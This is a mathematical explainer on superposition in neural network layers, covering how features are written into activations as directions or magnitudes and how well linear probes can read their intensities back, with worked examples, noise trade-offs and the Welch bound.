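# Superposition in neural networks: how features are stored by direction or by magnitude, and what a linear probe can read back

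## Features, directions and linear probes

In superposition, a layer of a neural network stores many properties of its input at once along overlapping directions, usually more properties than the layer has neurons. The layer turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of $d$ numbers called activations, one per neuron. This list is a vector, an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions. A language model seems to need far more concepts than it has neurons in a layer, so researchers suspect that the concepts share the space. If they do, the practical question is how accurately a later layer, or a researcher, can work out the strength of each concept from the activations alone.

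In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea the form that most later theory uses and trained small networks in which it occurs. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) defined it formally.

### The additive mixture

A feature is a property of the input that has a numerical value. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give examples such as whether a text is a question and whether it is about dogs. Some features are on or off. Others come in degrees, like how strongly a text expresses anger. (Anger is a realistic case: Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic.)

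The value of feature $i$ on a given input is its intensity, $f_i$. It belongs to the text, whether or not any network ever processes that text, and it may depend on the words in a very complicated way. As Elhage and colleagues point out, only the next step, from intensities to activations, is linear. In that step each feature has a fixed representation vector $w_i$, a list of $d$ numbers, and the layer adds up the vectors of all $n$ features in proportion to their intensities:

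$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

The result $h$ is the additive mixture. Real activations also contain a remainder that the listed features do not account for. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for it.

Take a layer with two neurons and two features. Anger has the representation vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and "is a question" has $(1, 0)$; both vectors have length 1. A mildly angry question, with anger at 0.5 and question at 1, gives

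$$h = 0.5\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 1\,(1,\ 0) = (1.3,\ 0.4).$$

Anyone who inspects the layer sees only 1.3 and 0.4.

### Linear probes and two standards of success

The simplest tool for getting an intensity back is a linear probe: a vector $b_i$, sometimes with a constant added, whose dot product with $h$ estimates $f_i$. (To take a dot product, multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add the results.) Putting the additive mixture into the dot product shows what a probe without a constant picks up:

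$$b_i \cdot h = (b_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (b_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

The first term is the signal. The rest is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other active features.

An obvious choice for $b_i$ is the feature's own unit-length representation vector, which makes a matched probe. For the angry question, this probe returns $0.6 \times 1.3 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 1.1$, although the true intensity is 0.5. The extra 0.6 comes from the question feature, whose vector has a dot product of 0.6 with anger's. The probe $(0, 1.25)$ gives no weight to the first neuron, the only one the question feature activates, and returns exactly 0.5. The best vector for reading out a feature can therefore differ from the vector that represents it in the layer. Garg and colleagues give another example, with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose representation vectors overlap.

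Researchers rarely know the representation vectors of a trained network, so they usually gather inputs with known intensities, record the activations and fit $b_i$ until the readings match those intensities. Garg and colleagues cite 2016 work by Alain and Bengio, who found that linear classifiers could extract features such as the presence of a cat or a dog better from deeper layers of vision models.

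How close does a reading have to be? One standard fixes a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and demands

$$|b_i \cdot h - f_i| < \varepsilon$$

on every allowed input, for instance on every input with at most $k$ active features. The other standard averages over a distribution of inputs. It uses the share of the feature's variance that the decoder explains, where $\hat f_i$ is the decoder's estimate:

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}$$

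A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

A decoder can do well on either standard and badly on the other. Suppose a feature is on in half of all inputs, and a decoder reads it perfectly except on one input in a thousand, where it is off by 1. The mean squared error is 0.001 against a variance of 0.25, so $R^2$ is 0.996, yet the decoder fails every tolerance below 1. Now suppose a feature is on in only one input in a thousand, and a probe misses by 0.1 every time, sometimes high and sometimes low. The probe meets a tolerance of 0.2, but its mean squared error is 0.01, about ten times the feature's variance. Its $R^2$ is therefore about −9, far worse than always guessing the mean. Shi and colleagues accordingly advise fixing the feature distribution, the kind of decoder and the accuracy criterion when comparing recovery claims.

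A weaker test for on/off features requires only that the probe give every positive example a higher reading than every negative one. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call this the standard definition of a linearly represented feature, but they don't use it because the gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small. Two features can each pass the test without any linear boundary separating the inputs that have both from the rest, even after another layer of processing. The paper uses the tolerance standard instead, because when two features meet it, another layer can make the inputs that have both linearly separable from the rest.

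### Writing in and reading out

Much of this is known in the literature as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, on which networks represent some features as linear directions, from a strong version, on which they represent all features that way. Garg and colleagues also separate two claims that the name can refer to. They define linear representation as the claim that $h$ is an additive mixture of features, written in with the vectors $w_i$. They define linear accessibility as the claim that vectors $b_i$ exist with which linear probes can read the features out to within a tolerance.

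In 2022, Elhage and colleagues treated linear representation and linear accessibility as a single property, in a passage that Garg and colleagues quote: "Linear representations make features 'linearly accessible.'" They did so because they assumed that a neuron in the next layer could select any linearly represented feature in one step. Such a neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations and then applies a nonlinear function, so its weights act as a linear probe.

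With two features in two dimensions, a linear probe can recover each intensity exactly. This fails if the example gains a third feature, sarcasm, with the vector $(0, 1)$. Anger's vector is now 0.6 times the question vector plus 0.8 times the sarcasm vector, so a linear probe that outputs nearly zero for questions and sarcasm must also output nearly zero for anger. Intensities run from 0 to 1, and in the easiest case only one feature is active at a time. Even then, the best linear probe for anger has a worst-case error of 5/14, or about 0.36, with a constant term allowed. A decoder that first checks which of the three directions $h$ points in, and then measures its length, recovers every intensity perfectly. The layer therefore has linear representation, because the activation is still an exact sum of the scaled feature vectors, but it lacks linear accessibility at any tolerance tighter than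 0.36. Garg and colleagues proved that a layer needs more dimensions if the readout has to be linear.

A linear probe can also read a feature accurately when the feature isn't stored as a fixed direction scaled by its value. Suppose a two-neuron layer holds $(f, f^2)$. The probe $(1, 0)$ reads $f$ without error, but no fixed vector multiplied by $f$ produces those activations, since doubling $f$ doubles the first number and quadruples the second. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) contains a similar argument about classifiers. Moving activations within the region that a set of classifiers assigns to them can destroy the additive structure while leaving every classification correct. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) found that a network with random, untrained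 weights can also allow an accurate linear readout if it is wide enough.

Steering a model by adding a multiple of some vector to its activations relies on linear representation, while training probes relies on linear accessibility. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to write activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, rely on both because they encode and decode linearly.

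Older papers use different vocabulary. Hänni and colleagues use "linearly represented" with error $\varepsilon$ to mean what Garg and colleagues call linearly accessible. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), defined a linear representation as one in which features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. Olah suggested a third property, "almost linearly readable", but was not confident that it belonged in the definition. The speaker in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* counted at least three distinct things that people have studied under that name.

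### Polysemantic neurons

Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, the observation it was supposed to explain. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer without superposition, as Shi and colleagues show with a rotation.

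If the first neuron represents anger and the second represents question, the features' vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The angry question from before, with intensities 0.5 and 1, now produces activations of about $(-0.35, 1.06)$. Each neuron depends on both features, so studying the neurons one at a time would be confusing. But the two vectors are still at right angles, so the matched probes recover both intensities. Anger's probe gives $0.71 \times (-0.35 + 1.06)$, which is 0.5, and the question's gives $0.71 \times (0.35 + 1.06)$, which is 1. Rotating the axes back restores one feature per neuron, so the rotation loses no information.

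Prieto and colleagues deal with this by defining superposition without reference to neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's representation vector has a nonzero dot product with at least one other's, and if a single decoder recovers all the features to a chosen $R^2$. Rotations preserve dot products, so they cannot create or remove superposition. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) likewise treats superposition as a property of the representation space rather than of individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues had described superposition more loosely, as having more features than dimensions. The usual case fits both descriptions, because $d$ dimensions have room for only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions.

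The neuron axes still matter, because many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This is often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU applied to the rotated activations turns $(-0.35, 1.06)$ into $(0, 1.06)$, and both matched probes then return 0.75. Elhage and colleagues say that such layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the activation function singles out the neuron axes and may encourage features to line up with them. Word embeddings, the vectors a language model first uses to represent words, have no such function acting on them, so they have no privileged basis.

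### Three encodings and two meanings of magnitude

A network can arrange its representation vectors in three broad ways. In an orthogonal encoding, each feature's direction is at right angles to all the others. In an angular encoding, features outnumber dimensions, and a decoder distinguishes them by their overlapping directions. In a magnitude encoding, features share a direction, and a decoder distinguishes them by the scale at which the network adds each one.

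These labels are descriptive; the field has no established taxonomy, and other authors use different names. Elhage and colleagues write of "almost-orthogonal directions" where this report says "angular encoding". Prieto and colleagues classify superposition by decoder instead of by geometry. They call it "linear superposition" if a linear decoder recovers the features well enough, and "non-linear superposition" if only some other decoder does. An angular encoding can be either kind. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) coined "onion representations" for magnitude encodings in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists them as "onion/concentric".

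"Magnitude" usually means strength. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes the common view that an activation vector's direction carries its meaning and its length loosely encodes intensity. For gradable properties such as loudness or redness, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the length tracks how much of the property is present. In every linear code, including orthogonal and angular encodings, more length along the direction for anger means more anger.

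In a magnitude encoding, the length along a direction identifies which feature is present. Suppose two on/off features share a direction, and the network adds the first with length 1 and the second with length 10. A length of 1 then means the first feature, 10 means the second, and 11 means both. Someone who assumed that length measures strength would mistake 10 for ten times as much of the first feature. *Codebook Features* (2023) gives an example with three features on one line. A later layer computes $x$, $2x - 1$ and $5x - 7$ from the length $x$ and compares them to find the largest. The first is largest when $x$ is below 1, the second when $x$ is between 1 and 2, and the third when $x$ is above 2.

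In the additive formula, feature $i$ contributes $f_i w_i$ to the activations, and the length of that contribution is the intensity $f_i$ times the length of $w_i$. "Magnitude" usually refers to $f_i$, while a magnitude encoding depends on the length of $w_i$. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also separates these factors, using the feature vector for how strongly a layer encodes a feature in general and the feature's activation for how much of the feature is present in a particular input. The two factors can't be determined from the total length alone, because an intensity of 1 with a vector of length 10 gives the same total as an intensity of 10 with a vector of length 1.

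Csordás and colleagues studied networks that had to memorize a sequence of symbols and repeat it. In the smallest networks, the scale of a symbol's vector marked its position in the sequence. They call this representation non-linear because any direction cuts across several layers of the onion. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the features in the toy version with lengths 1 and 10 are still linearly represented, since the activation is a plain sum, but the feature with the smaller scale is not linearly accessible.

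## Orthogonal and linearly independent directions

If a layer stores no more features than it has dimensions, linear probes can often recover every intensity exactly, even when the features' directions overlap. Apart from interference, the main obstacle is noise, the remainder in the activations that the listed features do not account for. Adding it to the mixture as a vector $\xi$ gives a probe's reading a third part:

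$$b_i \cdot h = \underbrace{(b_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (b_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{interference}} + \underbrace{b_i \cdot \xi}_{\text{noise}}$$

Shi and colleagues use the same decomposition and call the middle part cross-talk. Exact recovery without noise requires $b_i \cdot w_i = 1$ and $b_i \cdot w_j = 0$ for every $j \neq i$. If each neuron has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the reading has variance $\sigma^2 \|b_i\|^2$, where $\|b_i\|$ is the length of the probe. Doubling the probe's length therefore quadruples the noise variance.

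### Orthogonal directions

Suppose all the representation vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Then $w_i \cdot w_i = 1$ and $w_i \cdot w_j = 0$, and the matched probe gives

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + w_i \cdot \xi.$$

The interference is zero for every combination of intensities, so all $n$ features can be active at once, and this encoding does not require sparsity. The reading has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible for an exact probe of a unit-length vector, because a probe shorter than 1 cannot have a dot product of 1 with that vector.

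The drawback is that only $d$ orthogonal directions fit in $d$ dimensions. To see why, suppose some weighted sum of the vectors, $c_1 w_1 + \dots + c_n w_n$, equals zero. Taking the dot product with any $w_i$ leaves only $c_i$, so every weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ linearly independent vectors.

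### Exact recovery without right angles

Right angles are more than exact recovery needs. Take two unit vectors 60 degrees apart,

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right),$$

with intensities 2 and 1 and no noise. The activations are $h = (2.5,\ 0.866)$. The matched probes read 2.5 and 2.0. Since $w_1 \cdot w_2 = \tfrac12$, each has added half of the other feature's intensity to its own.

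A better probe for the first feature has to be at right angles to $w_2$. In two dimensions that leaves one line to choose from, and the requirement $b_1 \cdot w_1 = 1$ then fixes the length. The same reasoning gives the second probe:

$$b_1 = \left(1,\ -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\right), \qquad b_2 = \left(0,\ \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{3}}\right)$$

The first gives $2.5 - 0.866/\sqrt3 = 2$ and the second gives $0.866 \times 2/\sqrt3 = 1$. Both are exact, as they would be for any other pair of intensities.

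One can reach the same probes by algebra. The matched readings, call them $r_1$ and $r_2$, satisfy two equations in two unknowns:

$$r_1 = f_1 + \tfrac12 f_2, \qquad r_2 = \tfrac12 f_1 + f_2$$

Solving them gives $f_1 = \tfrac43 (r_1 - \tfrac12 r_2)$. With readings of 2.5 and 2.0, $f_1 = \tfrac43 \times 1.5 = 2$. The exact probe is therefore $b_1 = \tfrac43 (w_1 - \tfrac12 w_2)$, which is the feature's own vector minus half the vector that interferes with it, rescaled by $\tfrac43$.

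For more features, collect the representation vectors as the columns of a matrix $W$, so that $h = Wf$ in the absence of noise. The matched readings are then $W^\top h = W^\top W f$. The matrix $W^\top W$, called the Gram matrix, holds the dot product of every pair of representation vectors. It has an inverse exactly when the vectors are linearly independent, and multiplying by that inverse undoes the mixing:

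$$f = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top h$$

The matrix $(W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$, and its rows $b_i$ are exact probes. When $n = d$, it is the ordinary inverse and there are no other exact probes. When $n < d$, there are many others, because adding to $b_i$ any vector orthogonal to all the representation vectors doesn't change a noiseless reading. The pseudo-inverse gives the shortest exact probe for each feature, which is also the least noisy if the noise is independent and equally strong in every neuron.

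If the feature directions are not linearly independent, no decoder, linear or not, can recover every combination of features exactly. In the earlier example, anger has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, question $(1, 0)$ and sarcasm $(0, 1)$. A text with anger at 1 and nothing else produces the activations $(0.6, 0.8)$. So does a sarcastic question with no anger, if question is at 0.6 and sarcasm at 0.8. A decoder could tell the two texts apart only if there were some restriction on which features can be active together.

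When features outnumber dimensions, the pseudo-inverse still exists, but its readings are approximations. Shi and colleagues calculate that, if the intensities are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and there is no noise, the squared error of any set of linear probes, summed over all features, is at least $n - d$ times the variance of one feature. This minimum equals the total error from reading $d$ features perfectly and guessing the mean for the rest. The average $R^2$ across features therefore cannot exceed $d/n$.

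Matched probes are often worse than this. For unit-length vectors, their total error is at least $n(n-d)/d$ times the variance of one feature. Three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another in a plane reach both limits. Their matched probes have a total error of 1.5 and an average $R^2$ of 0.5, compared with 1 and 0.67 for the pseudo-inverse probes. In this symmetrical case, the pseudo-inverse probes point in the same directions as the matched probes but are a third shorter, which loses some signal but removes more interference.

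### The price in noise

The exact probes in the 60-degree example are longer than 1, so they pick up extra noise. Let $\theta$ be the angle between two unit-length representation vectors. A probe for the first feature that ignores the second can only use the part of $w_1$ that is at right angles to $w_2$. This part has length $\sin\theta$, so the probe needs length $1/\sin\theta$ to bring the signal back to full strength. The noise variance of the reading is

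$$\sigma^2 \|b_1\|^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sin^2\theta}.$$

At 60 degrees the factor is 1.33, which hardly matters, but at 10 degrees it is about 33. At zero degrees the features have the same direction and no exact linear probe exists, so reading them back requires another kind of decoder.

This raises the question of when it is worth removing the interference at all. If the noise averages zero and is unrelated to the features, the matched probe for the first feature has a mean squared error of $\cos^2\theta\;\mathbb{E}[f_2^2] + \sigma^2$, where the first term is interference. The exact probe has no interference and an error of $\sigma^2/\sin^2\theta$. A little algebra shows that the exact probe is better when

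$$\sigma^2 < \sin^2\theta\;\mathbb{E}[f_2^2].$$

| Angle between the two vectors | Noise variance of the exact probe, relative to the matched probe | The exact probe is better if the noise variance is below this share of $\mathbb{E}[f_2^2]$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | (the two probes are identical) |
| 60° | 1.33 | 75% |
| 30° | 4 | 25% |
| 10° | 33 | 3% |
| 1° | 3,300 | 0.03% |

When the two directions are 10 degrees apart, with $\mathbb{E}[f_2^2] = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.01, the exact probe has a mean squared error of 0.33 and the matched probe has 0.98. If the noise variance is 0.1 instead, the matched probe does better, with an error of 1.07 against 3.3 for the exact probe. The linear probe with the smallest error is usually a compromise between the two, and probes fitted to data tend towards it.

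Noise in real recordings is rarely independent across channels, and when it isn't, a good probe can differ greatly from the vector of the feature it reads. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two channels. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The signal's representation vector is $(1, 0)$, but the best probe is $(1, -1)$, which subtracts the heartbeat and leaves the signal. This probe weights both channels equally in magnitude, although the second contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used probe weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

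A probe can even give an empty channel more weight than one that carries the signal. In another example from the same paper, the first channel alone correlates with the class label at 0.83 and the second at 0.04. The optimal linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the second helps to cancel it. Haufe and colleagues explain that a probe has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The feature's own representation vector is the best direction for amplifying the signal, but suppressing the disturbances turns the probe towards right angles with the strongest of them.

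### Nearly parallel features that linear probes can separate

The coefficient of each interference term is $b_i \cdot w_j$, a dot product between one feature's probe and another feature's representation vector. The angle between $w_i$ and $w_j$ does not appear in it. Garg and colleagues therefore state the requirement for linear accessibility as follows: each feature's probe must be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of the other features. The representation vectors need not be nearly orthogonal to one another. (For matched probes the two conditions coincide, which may be why people often run them together.)

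In a construction by Garg and colleagues, linear probes read every feature to within the chosen tolerance, even though the features' representation vectors are almost parallel to one another. The probes are also almost parallel to one another, and each probe is almost orthogonal to the representation vector of its own feature.

The construction starts with a private direction $c_i$ for each feature and two shared directions, $p$ and $q$, all of length 1. It then adds a large multiple of one shared direction to every representation vector and the same multiple of the other to every probe:

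$$w_i = c_i + \lambda p, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda q$$

Suppose first that all the starting directions are exactly orthogonal. Then every term in $b_i \cdot w_j$ that involves $p$ or $q$ vanishes, leaving $c_i \cdot c_j$, which is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The readings are therefore exact for any $\lambda$, but the angles depend on $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the cosine of the angle between two representation vectors, $\lambda^2/(1+\lambda^2)$, approaches 1, and the cosine of the angle between a feature's probe and its representation vector, $1/(1+\lambda^2)$, approaches 0.

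Four neurons and two features are enough to see it happen. With $\lambda = 10$,

$$w_1 = (1, 0, 10, 0), \quad w_2 = (0, 1, 10, 0), \quad b_1 = (1, 0, 0, 10), \quad b_2 = (0, 1, 0, 10).$$

The representation vectors are about 8 degrees apart, and each probe is about 89.4 degrees from the vector of the feature it reads. When the features have intensities 2 and 1, the activations are $(2, 1, 30, 0)$ and the probes return 2 and 1.

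Garg and colleagues use directions that are only nearly orthogonal, so their version can hold more features than dimensions, but each reading has a small error. It needs more dimensions than an ordinary arrangement of nearly orthogonal vectors, but only by a factor that does not grow with the number of features. Giving $p$ and $q$ each a dimension of its own, as in the four-neuron example, avoids this factor. The readings are then the same as if the shared directions were absent, and the construction needs two extra dimensions.

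Some of this strangeness comes only from the choice of probe. No feature in the example activates the fourth neuron, so the probe's large weight there adds only noise. Setting that weight to zero gives the probe $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, which is just as accurate and has a noise variance of $\sigma^2$ instead of $101\sigma^2$. But no choice of probe can remove the component that the representation vectors share, the 30 in the third neuron, from the activations. This component is far larger than the entries that distinguish the two features.

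The probe $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ avoids the noise penalty for small angles because these vectors are ten times as long as unit vectors, which makes up for the 8-degree angle between them. By the formula above, unit vectors at the same angle would multiply the noise variance by about 51.

### Bounded lengths bring the directions back together

Since the construction depends on long vectors, limiting their length restricts it. Garg and colleagues suppose that no representation vector or probe is longer than some $\gamma \geq 1$ and that every reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the true intensity. When feature $i$ alone is active at intensity 1, its probe must then return more than $1 - \varepsilon$. A dot product equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and the lengths contribute at most $\gamma^2$, so

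$$\cos(b_i, w_i) \geq \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}.$$

The four-neuron example sits exactly on this bound. Its vectors have length $\sqrt{101}$, its error is zero, and the cosine is $1/101$.

A second bound concerns different features. The probe $b_i$ has to be close in direction to $w_i$ and almost orthogonal to $w_j$, so $w_i$ and $w_j$ cannot be too close to each other:

$$\cos(w_i, w_j) \leq \frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{1-\varepsilon} + \sqrt{1 - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\gamma^4}}$$

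The same limit holds for a pair of probes. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero with $\gamma = 1$, the first cosine goes to 1 and the second to 0. Each feature is then written and read along a single direction, and different features have orthogonal directions. Many people picture this when they speak of features as directions.

The bounds weaken quickly away from that limit. At $\gamma = 1$, two representation vectors must be at least 81 degrees apart with a tolerance of 0.01, but only about 57 degrees apart with a tolerance of 0.1. If the vectors may have length 1.5, again with a tolerance of 0.1, the second bound only requires the cosine to be below a value greater than 1, which is always true. The result therefore rules out nearly parallel features when lengths are close to 1 and readings are accurate, but it barely constrains a network whose vectors are moderately longer. The additive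 formula does not itself keep the lengths near 1.

### Which vector is a feature's "true" direction?

Sparse autoencoders have made this a practical question. A feature's decoder weights, which rebuild the activations, often point in a different direction from its encoder weights, which detect the feature. Garg and colleagues report some confusion over which is the real feature vector. In their account, the decoder weights correspond to the representation vector and the encoder weights to the probe. Neuroscientists call the representation vector an "activation pattern" and the probe an "extraction filter".

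Steering a model with a feature's probe instead of its representation vector can unintentionally change other features. In the 60-degree example, adding $w_1$ to the activations raises the first intensity by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding the exact probe $b_1$ instead raises the first intensity by 1.33 and lowers the second by 0.67, because $b_1$ is a mixture of the two representation vectors.

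If one of the two has to count as "the" direction, the representation vector has the better claim, since it depends on less. Put a new feature into the layer, or change the noise, and the best probe for an old feature may move while the old representation vector stays where it was. But a researcher who has trained a probe on a real network has only the probe. Haufe and colleagues give a formula for getting from one to the other. For a single probe $b$ it is

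$$w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h)\, b}{\mathrm{Var}(b \cdot h)},$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(h)$ is the matrix of covariances between neurons. In the heartbeat example, if signal and heartbeat are independent, the formula turns the probe $(1, -1)$ back into $(1, 0)$, as it should. It also shows when a probe can double as a representation vector. That happens if the neurons are uncorrelated and equally variable, a condition that brain recordings hardly ever meet.

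Language models don't seem to meet this condition either. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) applied the formula to 150 probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied activation vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once, and each probe predicted whether a given vector would produce the right answer in that run. The median cosine between a probe and its activation pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The patterns were also more stable than the probes. When the researchers trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions, the two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the corresponding patterns.

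The patterns agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99, with a simpler estimate, the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Haufe and colleagues note that for probes fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is exactly proportional to the covariance between the activations and the label, and with two classes this covariance is proportional to the difference in means. The probes here used a different fitting method, but one would still expect the two estimates to be close.

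Nor does their agreement prove that either one is the representation vector. In the additive mixture, if the noise is unrelated to feature $i$, the covariance between the activations and that feature is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, f_i) = \mathrm{Var}(f_i)\, w_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(f_j, f_i)\, w_j.$$

The difference in means for feature $i$ points along $w_i$ when the feature is uncorrelated with the rest. Otherwise it also includes part of the vector for every feature that tends to occur with feature $i$. If angry texts in a dataset are mostly questions, the difference in means for anger will contain a good deal of the question vector.

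Something like this seems to happen in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper studies six properties related to how a model assesses its own thinking, and for each one it takes the difference between mean activations in two contrasting conditions. In Qwen3-235B, a single shared direction accounts for 96.1 percent of the variation among the six difference vectors. The paper attributes this direction to a general signal that the prompt has been modified. But the vectors of probes trained to detect the six properties are nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.05.

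This looks a lot like the four-neuron example, with a large shared component in every representation vector and probes that are unaffected by it. But the numbers would be the same if "the prompt has been modified" were a separate feature that was active whenever any of the six was, and the difference in means cannot distinguish these cases. The near-orthogonality of the probes is also weak evidence, since unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal. The probes in Llama-4 Scout were less accurate but just as close to orthogonal.

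A more direct way to estimate representation vectors is to reverse the regression and predict the activations from the features. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this an encoding probe and argues that it and the usual decoding probe answer complementary questions. Because an encoding probe can include many features at once, it can separate the effects of correlated features such as anger and question. To do so, it needs a list of the relevant features and some inputs where one correlated feature occurs without the other.

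## Nearly orthogonal directions for sparse features

A layer with more features than dimensions cannot give every combination of feature intensities its own activations, but some of those combinations may never occur. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue lie at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, each with an intensity from 0 to 1. A dark red, with only red at 1/3, then produces the same activations as a salmon with red at 1 and the other two at 2/3. If a color may contain at most two of the three, salmon is excluded and each remaining color has its own point in the plane.

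Sparsity also helps linear probes. Only active features interfere, so a probe's output contains at most $k$ unwanted terms instead of $n-1$, and each term can be small because a space of many dimensions has room for nearly orthogonal directions. The required number of dimensions, $d$, depends on which inputs the probe has to handle. It must grow almost as fast as $k^2$ if the probe has to work for every set of $k$ active features, but only in proportion to $k$, up to a logarithmic factor, if the probe just has to work for a typical set.

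### Coherence and the Welch bound

The coherence of a set of unit-length representation vectors is the largest overlap between any two of them:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j|$$

It is 0 for orthogonal directions, 1/2 for the three colors and 1 if two features share a direction. When $n > d$ it cannot be 0, and the Welch bound gives the lowest value it could have:

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

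The proof needs only the Gram matrix $W^\top W$ of dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. At most $d$ of them are nonzero, because the vectors are $d$-dimensional. For a fixed sum, $d$ numbers have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least $n^2/d$. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal leaves at least $n(n-d)/d$ for the sum of the squared overlaps, which is the same quantity that limited the matched probes in the previous section. There are $n(n-1)$ overlaps, so their average square is at least $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$, and the largest square is at least as big.

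When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the bound is close to $1/\sqrt d$. With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.031, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees.

A set of vectors reaches the Welch bound only if every pair overlaps by the same amount and the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal. Mathematicians call such a set an equiangular tight frame. The three colors form one, but these sets are rare. No four vectors in the plane form one, and *On the rigidity of geometric and spectral properties of Grassmannian frames* (2016) notes that they are impossible once $n$ exceeds $d^2$. Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, study the more general problem of making the largest overlap as small as possible, whether or not it reaches the bound.

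### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

Two random vectors in high dimensions are almost always almost orthogonal (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors points along the first axis, their dot product is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages $1/d$. The dot product therefore typically has magnitude about $1/\sqrt d$, which is small when $d$ is large.

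A random pair therefore overlaps about as much as any pair in an ideal arrangement. Random directions do worse only because a large collection contains some unlucky pairs. To count them, Garg and colleagues use vectors whose entries are $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, each chosen by a coin flip. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of $d$ random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, gives

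$$\Pr\big(|w_i \cdot w_j| > \mu\big) \leq 2\,e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

There are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is at most $n^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. This chance is no more than $\delta$ if

$$d \geq \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(2\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so solving the formula for it gives $n = \sqrt{\delta}\;e^{d\mu^2/4}$ directions, which grows exponentially with $d$. University of Washington lecture notes use the same argument to prove that exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors fit in $d$ dimensions.

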